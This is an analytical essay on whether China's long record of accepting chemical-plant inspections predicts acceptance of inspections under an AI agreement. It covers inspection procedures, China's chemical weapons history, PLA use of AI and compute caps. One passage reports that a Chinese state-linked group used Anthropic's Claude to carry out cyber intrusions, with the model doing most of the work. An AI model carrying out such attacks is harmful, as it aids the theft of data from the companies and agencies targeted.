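# Why China's acceptance of chemical plant inspections may not predict its acceptance of AI inspections

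## The chemical inspections China accepted and the inference drawn from them

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is an arms control treaty that bans chemical weapons and has international inspectors visit civilian chemical plants to check that nobody is making them. It has been in force since 29 April 1997, and 193 states belong to it. China joined at the start, has the world's largest chemical industry and, by its own count, has received more of these inspections than any other member. People sometimes cite that record as evidence that China would also accept inspections under a possible international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The strength of that evidence depends on what the chemical inspections involve, what China gave up by accepting them and what it got in return.

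### What the treaty bans and which plants it covers

The treaty bans its members from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and members that had any agreed to destroy them. Eight states declared stockpiles totaling about 72,000 metric tons. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, observed by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspection body in The Hague. Most inspections since then have been at ordinary factories. The OPCW (2025) counted 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at industrial sites.

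Factories matter because much of chemistry is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The treaty therefore applies a General Purpose Criterion, under which a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps kinds and amounts that fit that purpose (Bertha 2021, *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the treaty adds three lists, called schedules, which rank chemicals by their danger and the extent of their civilian use.

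Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Members last extended it in 2019, adding the Novichok nerve agents after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that could be used as weapons or to make them, and that industry uses only in modest amounts. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that have been used as weapons but that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. A large number of other plants, called "other chemical production facilities", make organic chemicals that are not on any schedule. Inspectors are interested in these plants because multipurpose equipment could be switched to making more dangerous chemicals.

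Each member declares its plants to the OPCW when it joins and every year after that, reporting what they made in the past year and, for some plants, what they are expected to make in the next. The OPCW (2026) lists China among the states that had reported their 2025 activities by the 31 March 2026 deadline. Plants above certain sizes are open to inspection. In the table below, the thresholds and time limits come from the UK government's handbook for British factories, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), and the counts come from the OPCW.

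| Type of plant | Open to inspection if | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | declared at all | 24 hours | no limit | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | above 10 kg, 1 ton or 10 tons a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | above 200 tons a year | 120 hours | 24 hours | 374 | 10 |
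| Other | above 200 tons a year | 120 hours | 24 hours | 4,441 | 137 |

These are all routine inspections, which go only to sites that a government has declared and imply no suspicion. The treaty also provides for much harsher challenge inspections. Any member that suspects a violation can request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host gets 12 hours' notice, and the team may stay for 84 hours, working round the clock. The accused government has no right to refuse. As Bertha explains, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

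By the end of 2024, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, so China's long record consists of routine visits to sites it had declared. China seemed less receptive to the harsher challenge inspections, at least early on. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Tucker wrote in 2001 that China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia were among the governments that wanted a member to exhaust all consultations before it could request a challenge inspection. Tucker thought this position misread the treaty and would seriously weaken it.

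### A routine inspection from notice to report

The treaty sets the same basic procedure for every member, so the British handbook is a fair guide to what happens at a Chinese plant, with Chinese officials replacing the British ones. Inspectors most often visit factories in the "other" group.

The OPCW chooses sites with an algorithm that weighs how risky each site appears from its declaration and the date of any earlier inspection. It notifies the host government at least 120 hours before the inspectors arrive, and the country's national authority (the office that carries out the treaty domestically) then calls the company. In China, an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does this day-to-day work.

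An inspection team usually has two to four members, all nationals of member states whom the host government has accepted in advance. At the airport, government escorts open the team's written mandate, check the inspectors' passports against it, and check their equipment, which travels in sealed bags, against an approved list. The team must then reach the plant within 12 hours. It arrives knowing very little about the plant, because declarations do not describe how a factory makes its products. The company therefore gives a briefing of up to three hours on the layout, products and safety rules.

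After an optional tour and an agreed plan, the inspectors walk through the site. They ask to see production units, control rooms, disused plants, waste treatment, laboratories, warehouses and the first-aid room, presumably because its medicines can indicate what the workers handle. The inspectors do not operate the plant's machinery, and the company may shield confidential material unrelated to the treaty.

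Inspectors then go through the plant's records, where they do much of their checking. At a plant with scheduled chemicals, they draw up a mass balance. If a factory began the year with 20 tons of a listed chemical, made 300 more and can document that it used, sold or lost 290, it should have 30 tons left. If it has 12, it has to account for the missing 18. The check is lighter at an "other" plant, where inspectors use the previous year's records to confirm that total output falls within the range the government declared. Chemical sampling is possible but unusual, and took place on six of the 200 industry visits in 2024. Under the handbook, plant staff draw the samples while inspectors and escorts watch.

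The visit to an "other" plant ends within 24 hours, and the team then has up to 24 more hours to write its preliminary findings. The plant and the government read the draft, correct mistakes and identify business secrets, and then the team leader and the government's representative sign it. Before the inspectors leave, the escorts make sure they have wiped their computers and are taking no documents without the plant's consent. The final report usually follows within two weeks, and if nobody raises objections, it goes to the OPCW's Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

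A routine inspection usually takes a few days and leads to nothing more serious than corrections to a declaration. Inspectors grade any problem they find. For small errors in a declaration, they ask for further information. An "issue requiring further attention" is a more serious omission, such as a plant that the government failed to declare. The most serious grade, an "uncertainty," means that the team could not rule out banned activity at the site, either because records were missing or because the hosts denied it access to some areas. In 2024 the OPCW recorded no uncertainties worldwide and 11 issues requiring further attention. It asked for fuller declarations after 108 of the 200 visits.

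### How much China has accepted

China ratified the treaty on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. In *The People's Republic of China Report on the Implementation*, published in 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the country had declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022. Of these, 1,390 were large enough for inspection, about 28% of all such sites in the world. China had received 621 inspections by April 2023, of which 475 were under Article VI, the part of the treaty that deals with industry and other permitted activities, and 146 concerned chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned on Chinese soil.

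Later counts are higher. China's State Council Information Office reported 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported 710 by March 2025 in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025).

These figures all come from one interested party, but the OPCW's figures support both China's 28% share of the world's inspectable sites and the count of 508 industrial inspections. In its report on 2023, the OPCW (2024) broke down the world's inspectable sites by type. The rows add up to 4,972, of which China's 1,390 is 28%. (The printed total is 5,152, which does not match the rows and would make China's share 27%.) According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024), inspectors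 made their 500th industry visit in China in November 2024, which is consistent with 508 by the end of the year. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also reports the 500th visit, though it may have taken the fact from the OPCW. Neither organization confirms the total of 701 inspections, which also covers abandoned weapons.

The Director-General said those 500 visits made up a little more than 10% of all industry inspections since 1997. That is well below China's 28% share of the sites.

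Part of the gap may arise because the 28% describes a single recent year, while the 10% covers 27 years in which China's industry grew enormously. But there is a gap in recent years too. Between April 2023 and the end of 2024, the Chinese total rose by 80 inspections, from 621 to 701. The OPCW counted 13 inspections of abandoned weapons in China in 2024 alone, so at most 67 of the 80 were of industry, or about 40 a year. Even at that upper limit, a Chinese site had roughly a 1 in 35 chance of being inspected in a given year, compared with 1 in 25 worldwide. The two Chinese counts of industrial inspections, 475 and then 508, imply about 20 a year and a chance closer to 1 in 70. However, the two counts may not cover quite the same thing, because Article VI also covers Schedule 1 laboratories, and China's is at a military research institute.

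China ranks first in inspections mainly because it has so many factories. The average Chinese plant is inspected less often than the average plant elsewhere. Still, China has admitted hundreds of teams of foreign inspectors to its factories, and nothing in the OPCW's published accounts of 2023 and 2024 suggests that it turned any away. Inspections fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, when China accepted 15 teams in 2022 under a temporary arrangement, and returned to their earlier level in 2023. Chinese officials have nevertheless objected to how often inspectors visit and how the OPCW distributes inspections among countries, and in November 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for reform of the whole industry inspection mechanism.

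### From chemical plants to data centres

The argument is probably strongest when it starts from China's reasons to refuse chemical inspections. The chemical industry is huge, full of trade secrets and closely tied to weapons, and the Chinese state is secretive and guards its sovereignty. Even so, China wrote the treaty's duties into domestic law, set up offices to carry them out in the provinces and in some cities and counties, and has let foreign inspectors into its factories for more than 25 years, through several changes of leadership and a steep decline in relations with the United States. If China could accept this for chemicals, it might accept something similar for AI, which is also a dual-use technology in which civilian firms do work of military interest.

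The inference contains two claims. The first is that China could accept intrusive inspection. The record settles this, and it answers anyone who maintains that Beijing would never let foreign inspectors in as a matter of principle. The second is that China is likely to accept AI inspections, or at least more likely than one would otherwise have thought. The evidence for this is much weaker than it appears, because China made one large decision to join the treaty rather than 508 separate decisions to accept an industrial inspection. Once it had joined, the inspections were a legal duty that it could escape only by breaking the treaty or leaving it.

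A member that keeps hosting inspections without a public dispute shows some continuing willingness, because governments that have joined the treaty can still hinder inspections. Tucker describes American officials in the treaty's early years drawing the boundaries of plants so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. Still, the sample size for China agreeing to have an industry inspected under this treaty is close to one.

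It also matters what China would be agreeing to. No international treaty yet provides for AI inspections, and the phrase can cover very different things. Developers train and run frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. They use enormous amounts of the chips' processing power, known as compute, to train a model, the stage at which it acquires its abilities, and more to run it afterwards. An AI inspection is any check by outsiders on this process. At its simplest, inspectors might visit a data centre and check whether the number of chips matches a declaration. They might go further and review training records to see how the chips had been used, or test a finished model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems.

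Some of this would be familiar to a chemical inspector. If a company declares 10,000 chips and says it ran them continuously for 90 days, that makes 21.6 million chip-hours. If the training runs in its records account for only 15 million, the company has to explain the other 6.6 million, much as the missing 18 tons had to be explained. Other parts have no close equivalent at a chemical plant. Inspectors who test a model examine the product itself to find out what it can do, whereas at most chemical sites they establish little more than what the plant makes and roughly how much. A government could reasonably let inspectors count its chips but refuse to let them test its models. Whether China would accept AI inspections therefore depends on the kind of inspection, and a precedent suggesting that it would accept the mildest kind may not be evidence that it would accept the others.

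A state that meant to cheat on a chemical treaty would be foolish to do it in a factory on the OPCW's list, so the negotiators wanted challenge inspections to cover undeclared sites. An AI agreement would face the same problem with undeclared data centres. The Chinese precedent doesn't show whether China would accept inspections there, because no country, including China, has ever undergone a challenge inspection.

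### A ledger of costs and benefits

One way to test the inference is to compare what China gave up and gained by joining the chemical treaty with what it would give up and gain under an AI agreement.

The main drawback of joining an inspection agreement is usually military, because the state gives up or forgoes weapons or capabilities. The next is that it exposes commercial or military secrets to inspectors and to the governments that might learn from them. The last is the administrative burden. China coordinates its chemical obligations through a standing meeting of 17 government bodies, and by April 2023 it had filed 53 annual declarations on its chemical facilities. The burden for AI might be lighter in one respect, since there are far fewer large data centres than chemical plants, but nobody has yet designed the reporting procedures.

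A treaty can benefit a state by opening markets to members or closing them to outsiders. A state may also accept inspectors at home in order to bind its rivals or make a neighbour do something, which can be worth more to it than anything in its own factories. Finally, joining and complying can improve a government's standing with other countries or spare it embarrassment.

China's acceptance of the chemical treaty shows only that its government judged the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, not by how much or which considerations were decisive. If joining required China to give up very little, its acceptance shows a willingness to make small sacrifices, and it could still refuse large ones. An inference from one treaty to another therefore holds only as far as their benefits and drawbacks are alike. Differences between them could make China either more or less likely to accept an AI agreement.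 Such an agreement might require China to give up far more military potential than the chemical treaty did, but it might also constrain the United States in a way that Beijing would value highly, so a larger sacrifice does not by itself predict a refusal.

The dates of China's declarations, the number of inspections and the text of its official statements are all on record. But governments rarely publish how they weigh a treaty's benefits against its burdens, so outsiders have to infer Beijing's reasoning from its interests and actions. China's official explanation is that, as a victim of chemical weapons, it has always wanted a complete ban on them and on all other weapons of mass destruction. This may well be sincere, since Japanese forces used poison gas in China on a large scale during the Second World War. But that principle would not distinguish a treaty that burdens China lightly from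 one that burdens it heavily, and the forecast for AI depends on that distinction.

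## What China gave up militarily, and what AI limits would ask it to give up

China seems to have given up very little military power when it joined the chemical treaty. By its own account it had no chemical weapons left, and by the 1990s its armed forces had few uses for them. But the same armed forces want to build AI into nearly everything they do. How much the two cases differ depends on which AI an agreement would limit, because much of what the Chinese military uses is far less advanced than frontier AI.

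### The programme China declared

A country that joins the treaty has to declare any chemical weapons it holds and any plant that has made them since the start of 1946, even if the plant has closed. China declared plants but no weapons. According to *China Chemical Overview*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, it declared small-scale production facilities in 1997 and has since destroyed them under verification. Forman and Kelle (2022), who both used to work at the OPCW, write in *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific* that China declared only that it had destroyed its former production plants and that it does defensive research, which the treaty permits.

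China's chemical weapons programme may have been larger than "small-scale" suggests. In the US National Intelligence Council's conference volume *China and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), chemical weapons specialist Eric Croddy counted three destroyed plants and put their capacity at anywhere from the low hundreds to thousands of tons of chemical agent. The German gas attacks at Ypres in April 1915 used about 500 tons. China's programme could therefore have been large enough to use in war, even if it was tiny next to the Soviet Union's 40,000 tons. China has never published its declaration, as the Indian defence research institute IDSA (2008) points out, so outsiders can't settle the question.

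No one outside China knows exactly when it got rid of its chemical weapons. Croddy believed that China held a significant quantity until at least the late 1980s, though probably a small stockpile by superpower standards, and later destroyed what remained. NTI's *China Chemical Chronology* (2012) records a September 1993 foreign ministry statement that China had publicly committed itself not to produce or possess chemical weapons. The treaty took effect three and a half years later. If these accounts are right, China disposed of its weapons before any inspector could watch. The OPCW never counted them, though it did confirm that the plants were gone.

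China kept its defences against chemical weapons. The treaty lets members train troops for chemical defence and develop equipment for them, and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have had a corps for this since 1950. A report by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes public drills in February 2025 at which the PLA displayed new AI-enabled systems for surveillance and detection.

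China also kept the industry that could make the weapons again. Croddy noted that China was renouncing chemical weapons when it was most able to produce nerve agents in quantity, and that on a pessimistic view it could rebuild a large arsenal fairly quickly in a crisis. China could therefore partly recover the option it gave up, though it would have to break the treaty and might get caught.

### Why the weapons had lost their use

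Until the end of the Cold War, China's most plausible reason to want chemical weapons was to defend against the Soviet army. Croddy pieced together how the PLA might have used them, mostly from Chinese military handbooks. Its troops would have contaminated the ground in front of advancing Soviet tanks with mustard or nerve agent, thickened so that it lingered. Soviet soldiers would then have had to put on protective suits, keep searching for contamination and halt to clean their vehicles. This would not have stopped the Red Army, but it might have given the PLA time to regroup.

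Then the Soviet Union broke up and relations with Russia improved. That left India as the main opponent on land, and Croddy doubted that India alone was a reason to keep chemical weapons. Taiwan wasn't a much better reason, because only ballistic missiles and perhaps aircraft bombs could have carried the chemicals there, and China already had nuclear warheads.

Chemical weapons are also unreliable against a prepared enemy, as the PLA had good reason to know. It had measured the heads of some 40,000 soldiers to design a gas mask that fitted, and by 1987 it was using about 50 standard types of defensive equipment. Hydrogen cyanide, which Chinese handbooks discuss at length, works best on troops without masks and soon disperses, and sarin also evaporates quickly. Croddy examined a Chinese concept for a missile that would mix sarin in flight from two safer ingredients. He estimated that 500 kg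 of ingredients would deliver about 175 kg of nerve agent, and the missile would have to fly low and slowly over its target.

The main point is probably that China's nuclear deterrent did not depend on chemical weapons. Two PLA officers who wrote a handbook on them warned that using them could set off a nuclear war, since a country that had begun killing on that scale would have no reason to stop there. But China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so if it meant this literally, it could not have answered a chemical attack with a nuclear one. A chemical arsenal might have filled that gap, but a treaty that destroyed everyone else's chemical weapons would fill it more cheaply.

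All of this is inference. Croddy had only a few Chinese texts and found that many of them borrowed heavily from Western books, so they may be weak evidence of PLA plans. Still, China's behaviour in the negotiations supports the same conclusion. In August 1992, according to NTI's chronology, its chief negotiator complained that the draft treaty subjected too many irrelevant civilian factories to declaration and verification. The foreign minister also singled out verification as a weakness when he signed the treaty in January 1993. Neither official objected to giving up the weapons, although a government that wanted to keep a secret arsenal would have been unlikely to object openly.

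### If the American suspicions were right

China may, however, have had much more chemical weapons capability than it admitted, and American officials thought for years that it did. *Chemical and Biological Weapons*, a web page that the Federation of American Scientists last updated in 2008, presents the strongest version of this suspicion. It says China had an advanced programme, the full range of traditional chemical agents, and rockets, bombs, sprayers and short-range missiles to deliver them. It also says that almost no details had ever been made public.

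According to NTI, the US government's position softened over time. In its compliance report for 2001, the State Department concluded that China had an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile. By 2005 it said only that China could mobilize to produce chemical weapons, and that it had too little information to tell whether offensive research continued. In 2010 it could not confirm that China had fully explained its past activities, including a transfer of chemical agents to another country. In 2011 it judged that China had accurately declared its historical programme.

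While Albania was destroying its chemical weapons, it found munitions with Chinese markings. China never declared a transfer, and Forman and Kelle say nobody has fully established where the munitions came from.

The United States has since raised a different concern, about Chinese military research on toxins, such as animal venoms, and on drugs such as fentanyl that could incapacitate or kill people. The State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024) says that Washington cannot certify China's compliance because of this research, a position it has held since 2021. This is a weaker charge than the one against Burma, Iran, Russia and Syria, which the State Department certifies as breaking the treaty. China replied that it does not use fentanyl for law enforcement. American officials repeated their concern in the April 2025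 compliance report (The Washington Times, 2025).

Whether these suspicions are true changes what the precedent is worth, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose that before 1993 an observer gave one chance in four that China's government was "willing", meaning that it would accept inspections even at a serious military cost. Otherwise it was "reluctant" and would accept them only when they were cheap. (The numbers here are invented.)

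If China had almost nothing to lose by joining, a willing government and a reluctant one would have been equally likely to join, say 90% each. An observer who saw China join would then learn nothing about whether its government was willing, and would still put the chance of that at 25%.

Now suppose that China had a valuable arsenal and destroyed it. A willing government would still have had a 90% chance of joining, but a reluctant one only 20%. The chance that China's government is willing then rises from 25% to 0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2), or 60%. In this case, the American suspicions that people cite against China would make the precedent stronger.

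The last possibility is that China kept a secret programme because it was confident that inspectors would miss it. A reluctant government would join on those terms as readily as a willing one, so the estimate falls back to 25%. The precedent would also be a reason for concern, since a government that accepted chemical inspections because they were easy to evade might accept AI inspections for the same reason.

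Some evidence contradicts that last reading, at least for a large arsenal. The two PLA officers doubted that inspections could stop the spread of chemical know-how, but Croddy reports that they also thought intrusive inspections would make it very hard, perhaps nearly impossible, to produce large quantities in secret. A government with this view would not have counted on hiding thousands of tons. It could still have hoped to hide laboratory research, which is what Washington now worries about. The United States could request a challenge inspection, but the State Department says it prefers to try diplomacy first.

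China probably had a modest chemical weapons programme, lost its main reason for having it, and closed it before the treaty took effect. If so, the military sacrifice was small but not zero.

### What the Chinese military wants from AI

Chinese strategists describe the PLA's modernization in three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave it tanks, ships and aircraft. "Informatization" connected them through sensors and networks, so that a radar in one place could guide a missile fired from another. "Intelligentization" is supposed to add AI to the whole system. Software would sort the sensor data, suggest plans to commanders and control large numbers of uncrewed vehicles, and the side that decided faster would have the advantage.

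Military use of AI has been official Chinese policy since at least 2017, when the State Council's national AI plan called for AI to support command decisions, war games and military equipment. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government said that warfare was becoming informatized and that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In 2020, as part of its military goals for 2027, the Communist Party's leadership called for faster progress on mechanization, informatization and intelligent warfare together. Xi Jinping told the 2022 party congress that China should speed up the development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities.

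In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's State Council Information Office lists AI with missile defence, outer space and cyberspace among the fields whose military uses are changing the strategic balance between attack and defence. Chinese officials in the early 1990s had no comparable reason to think chemical weapons were about to change the balance between great powers.

The PLA depends on a policy called military-civil fusion to get this technology. The policy is meant to let the armed forces draw on civilian companies and universities, and to let civilian industry benefit from military research. It opens military contracts to private firms, funds joint laboratories and encourages common technical standards. Xi made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and in 2017 became head of a new commission to oversee it. Officials now use the name less because it alarmed foreign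 governments, and speak instead of "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities".

The policy matters here because leading AI models come from civilian developers. The PLA did not need China's dye and pesticide makers to invent new nerve agents for it in the 1990s. Now it does want the products of civilian AI firms, so a limit on those firms would reach the military even if the agreement never mentioned it. (It would also be hard for a visiting inspector to separate the two kinds of computing.)

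### What it buys and what it uses

Purchasing records are a somewhat better guide than plans to what an army has. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. The buyers wanted drones and other autonomous vehicles, software to analyse intelligence and recognize targets, tools to predict when equipment would fail, and systems for electronic warfare, training and command. The researchers estimated from these contracts that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which was less than 1% of China's official defence budget, then about $180 billion.

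McFaul, Bresnick and Chou repeated the exercise with newer records in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organizations that won at least two, about three quarters were private firms or other suppliers outside the traditional state defence industry. Military-civil fusion is evidently happening in practice, although the big state-owned groups still win much of the work.

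These records leave out secret contracts, which may include the most important ones. They also show only what units bought, and a unit can buy software that never works or that nobody uses. The evidence for actual use varies a lot between fields.

The evidence that China's military uses AI is strongest for drones. The PLA flies many kinds, and at its parade in Beijing in September 2025 it displayed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines. It is less clear how much these machines decide for themselves. A drone that follows a planned route and recognizes a runway uses AI, but it is far less autonomous than the swarms described in Chinese military writing, which would divide up targets among themselves after losing contact with their operators.

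Targeting and logistics get less attention than the swarms but are probably further along. An image-recognition program can search satellite pictures for ships, and a maintenance program can warn that an engine is wearing out. Both kinds of software are in routine civilian use, and the PLA has bought them for years. It is less certain whether the PLA can find a moving aircraft carrier, pass its position to a missile unit and keep updating that position during a war. Doing so would depend as much on satellites and radio links as on AI.

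The gap between ambition and practice looks widest in military command. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had built a planning system on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They said it had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. But this was a laboratory result that the developers announced themselves. Researchers at the PLA's National Defence University have built an "AI commander" that directs whole simulated campaigns, and the South China Morning Post reported in 2024 that they kept it strictly inside the laboratory. The party is unlikely to give software real authority over its troops because it worries so much about its own control of the army.

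PLA experts have their own doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 64 Chinese-language journal articles on the subject, many by PLA officers and researchers at defence companies. The writers worried that the PLA lacked good combat data, that its networks might fail under attack and that commanders could not trust systems they didn't understand. The shortage of data is hard to fix because China has not fought a major war since 1979.

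The Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, lists uncrewed systems, intelligence analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns as areas where the PLA is investing in AI. For most of these, the evidence shows investment rather than use. The main exception is cyber operations, where the evidence includes actual attacks.

### How much a limit on frontier training would cost

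An agreement on AI might ban certain weapons, or forbid AI from launching nuclear missiles. But the proposals that most need inspectors would limit the training of frontier models, usually by capping the compute a developer may use. How much the Chinese military would give up under such a cap depends on how much of its AI needs training on that scale.

Most of the uses above do not need a frontier model. A model that spots ships in satellite pictures or predicts engine failures needs the right data much more than an enormous data centre, and a small drone cannot carry the hardware to run a frontier model.

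Even the PLA's language models have been fairly modest. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an older model from the American company Meta. Meta's model had 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or word fragment, in the training data, which comes to about 1.6 × 10²³ operations for 2 trillion tokens.

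DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same calculation, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Reuters found that PLA units had asked for DeepSeek's models in about a dozen tenders in 2025, and that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had used one in a self-driving military vehicle.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If an international agreement capped training at the same level, DeepSeek-V3 would have used a third of the allowance and Meta's model less than a fiftieth. The PLA could have had both models, along with its drones, image recognition and maintenance software. A limit on frontier training would therefore not necessarily restrict the most important parts of China's military plans,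 even though AI is central to them.

A compute cap that takes nothing from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) today would still deprive it of models it would otherwise buy in a few years, because the military gets its AI some time after developers release it. DeepSeek's models were close to the frontier when they came out, and PLA units were asking for them within months. Better training methods would make up for some of the loss, since developers keep learning to get more out of the same compute. But if an agreement lowered the cap to cancel out those gains, the military would lose more every year.

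The other reply is that in some fields, most clearly cyber operations, the best model is worth far more than one that is good enough. The most capable models can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and a defender with a better model may find and fix the same flaws first. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic said a few of the attacks succeeded. It said the model did 80 to 90% of the work, including writing code to break in and sorting the stolen data, but sometimes invented passwords that didn't work.

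The attackers may have belonged to an intelligence service rather than the PLA. Still, the case shows that Chinese operators value frontier models enough to use an American one despite the risk that its developer would notice, which it did. An agreement that held back Chinese models would hurt China most in cyber operations. It would hurt much less if American models stopped advancing too, because Chinese networks have to withstand American attacks.

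AI's use in research could matter even more in the long run. A model that can do the work of good engineers would speed up the design of missiles, materials, chips and better AI. The benefit would reach the military through hundreds of civilian laboratories and would not appear in procurement records. This benefit is also the hardest to estimate because it depends on how capable the models become.

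The chemical case was much easier for Beijing in this respect. By 1993, armies had almost eighty years of experience with poison gas. Chinese officers could study its use at Ypres, examine protective masks and work out roughly what they were giving up. Nobody can work out the military value of the AI models of 2030. A cautious government might refuse to give up a capability that could turn out to decide wars, or it might want the limit even more because it fears the same capability in American hands.

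## Trade in chemicals and the economic stakes in AI

China gave up little military power when it joined the chemical treaty, so even a modest reward could have made joining worthwhile. Part of the reward was commercial, because the treaty restricts what members may trade with non-members. Chemical companies in a country that stayed out would have lost some of their suppliers and customers. Staying out of an AI agreement would carry no such penalty today, because no treaty governs who may buy AI chips or use AI models. The United States already refuses to sell China its best chips, for reasons unrelated to inspections.

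### The penalty for staying outside

The trade rules are stricter for more dangerous chemicals. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter by the OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar in a World Trade Organization publication, explains the rules for each schedule. Members may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, only for research, medical or protective purposes, and only after giving the OPCW 30 days' notice. These limits cost companies almost nothing, because Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas have almost no peaceful uses.

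Since 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, it has banned members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The ban affects businesses because these chemicals have commercial uses. Textile makers use thiodiglycol in dyeing, and DMMP is a flame retardant. The ban exempts consumer goods packaged for retail sale and products that contain very little of a Schedule 2 chemical, so it mainly affects bulk ingredients.

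Members may still sell Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members, but they first need a certificate from the buyer's government. Under the treaty's Verification Annex, which the OPCW publishes, that government has to state the type and quantity of the chemicals, who will use them and for what. It must also promise that nobody will use them for weapons or pass them on. American exporters still need these certificates, according to BIS, the US Commerce Department's export control agency. The rule covers only exports to non-members, so non-members can sell Schedule 3 chemicals to members without a certificate.

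If China had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a German textile company that bought thiodiglycol from a Chinese factory would have had to find another supplier in 2000. A German company that sold triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical found in cosmetics and cement, could have kept its Chinese customers, but only with certificates from Beijing that named them. The annex also required members to consider, after five years, whether Schedule 3 trade with outsiders needed more restrictions. Members have never banned that trade, but a government deciding in 1997 whether to join had to allow for a ban.

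Under Article XI, members must also carry out the treaty without hampering one another's economic or technological development. They have the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and know-how for peaceful purposes, and they must review their trade rules to bring them into line with the treaty.

The promise is vague, because it rules out trade restrictions between members only if they are incompatible with the members' treaty obligations. Developing countries thought it ruled out extra export controls on fellow members. According to *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders and French, 1999), the industrialized countries in the Australia Group kept theirs anyway. China objected to this group, which coordinates export controls outside the treaty, and still campaigns against such restrictions. In December 2024, according to China's Ministry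 of Foreign Affairs, the UN General Assembly adopted for the third time a Chinese-sponsored resolution urging governments to lift undue restrictions on developing countries' use of technology.

### What access was worth to China

NTI describes chemicals as a core industry in China's economic development and cites a 2008 Chinese report of 1,737 inspectable plants, about a third of the world's total at the time. In 1997, the year the treaty took effect, China exported about $10 billion of chemicals and imported about $19 billion, according to its customs statistics. As a net importer, China had good reason to avoid a rule that cut off supplies.

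Only part of this trade was in scheduled chemicals, and the share is hard to establish. As a rough comparison, the American industry's Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated during the Senate's ratification debate that staying out of the treaty could put $600 million of the industry's annual sales at risk. The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention repeated the figure in *Industry strongly supports CWC*. The association's president put the industry's total exports at $60 billion in a letter included in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, so the sales at risk equaled about 1% of exports.

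The association was lobbying for ratification, so it had a reason to choose a high number. But some opponents of the treaty agreed that staying out would hurt trade. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that called the treaty unverifiable and a burden to business, accepted that American producers would face stricter export limits if the United States didn't ratify.

If the same 1% applied to China, staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention would have put about $100 million of exports a year at risk, along with perhaps $190 million of imports. A higher guess is that 5% of China's chemical exports, or $500 million a year, were at risk. This is based on the OPCW's count at the end of 2024, in which Schedule 2 plants made up about 4.5% of inspectable sites. Both estimates are only illustrative, because Chinese companies made a different mix of products from American ones and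 the number of plants doesn't reliably indicate the value of their sales.

China's exports of all goods were about $183 billion in 1997, so even the generous estimate of the chemical trade at stake is less than 0.3% of the total. No government would give up an important weapon to protect so little trade. But the trade could easily be enough to justify accepting a few dozen visits a year by small teams of inspectors, and it was likely to grow with the industry.

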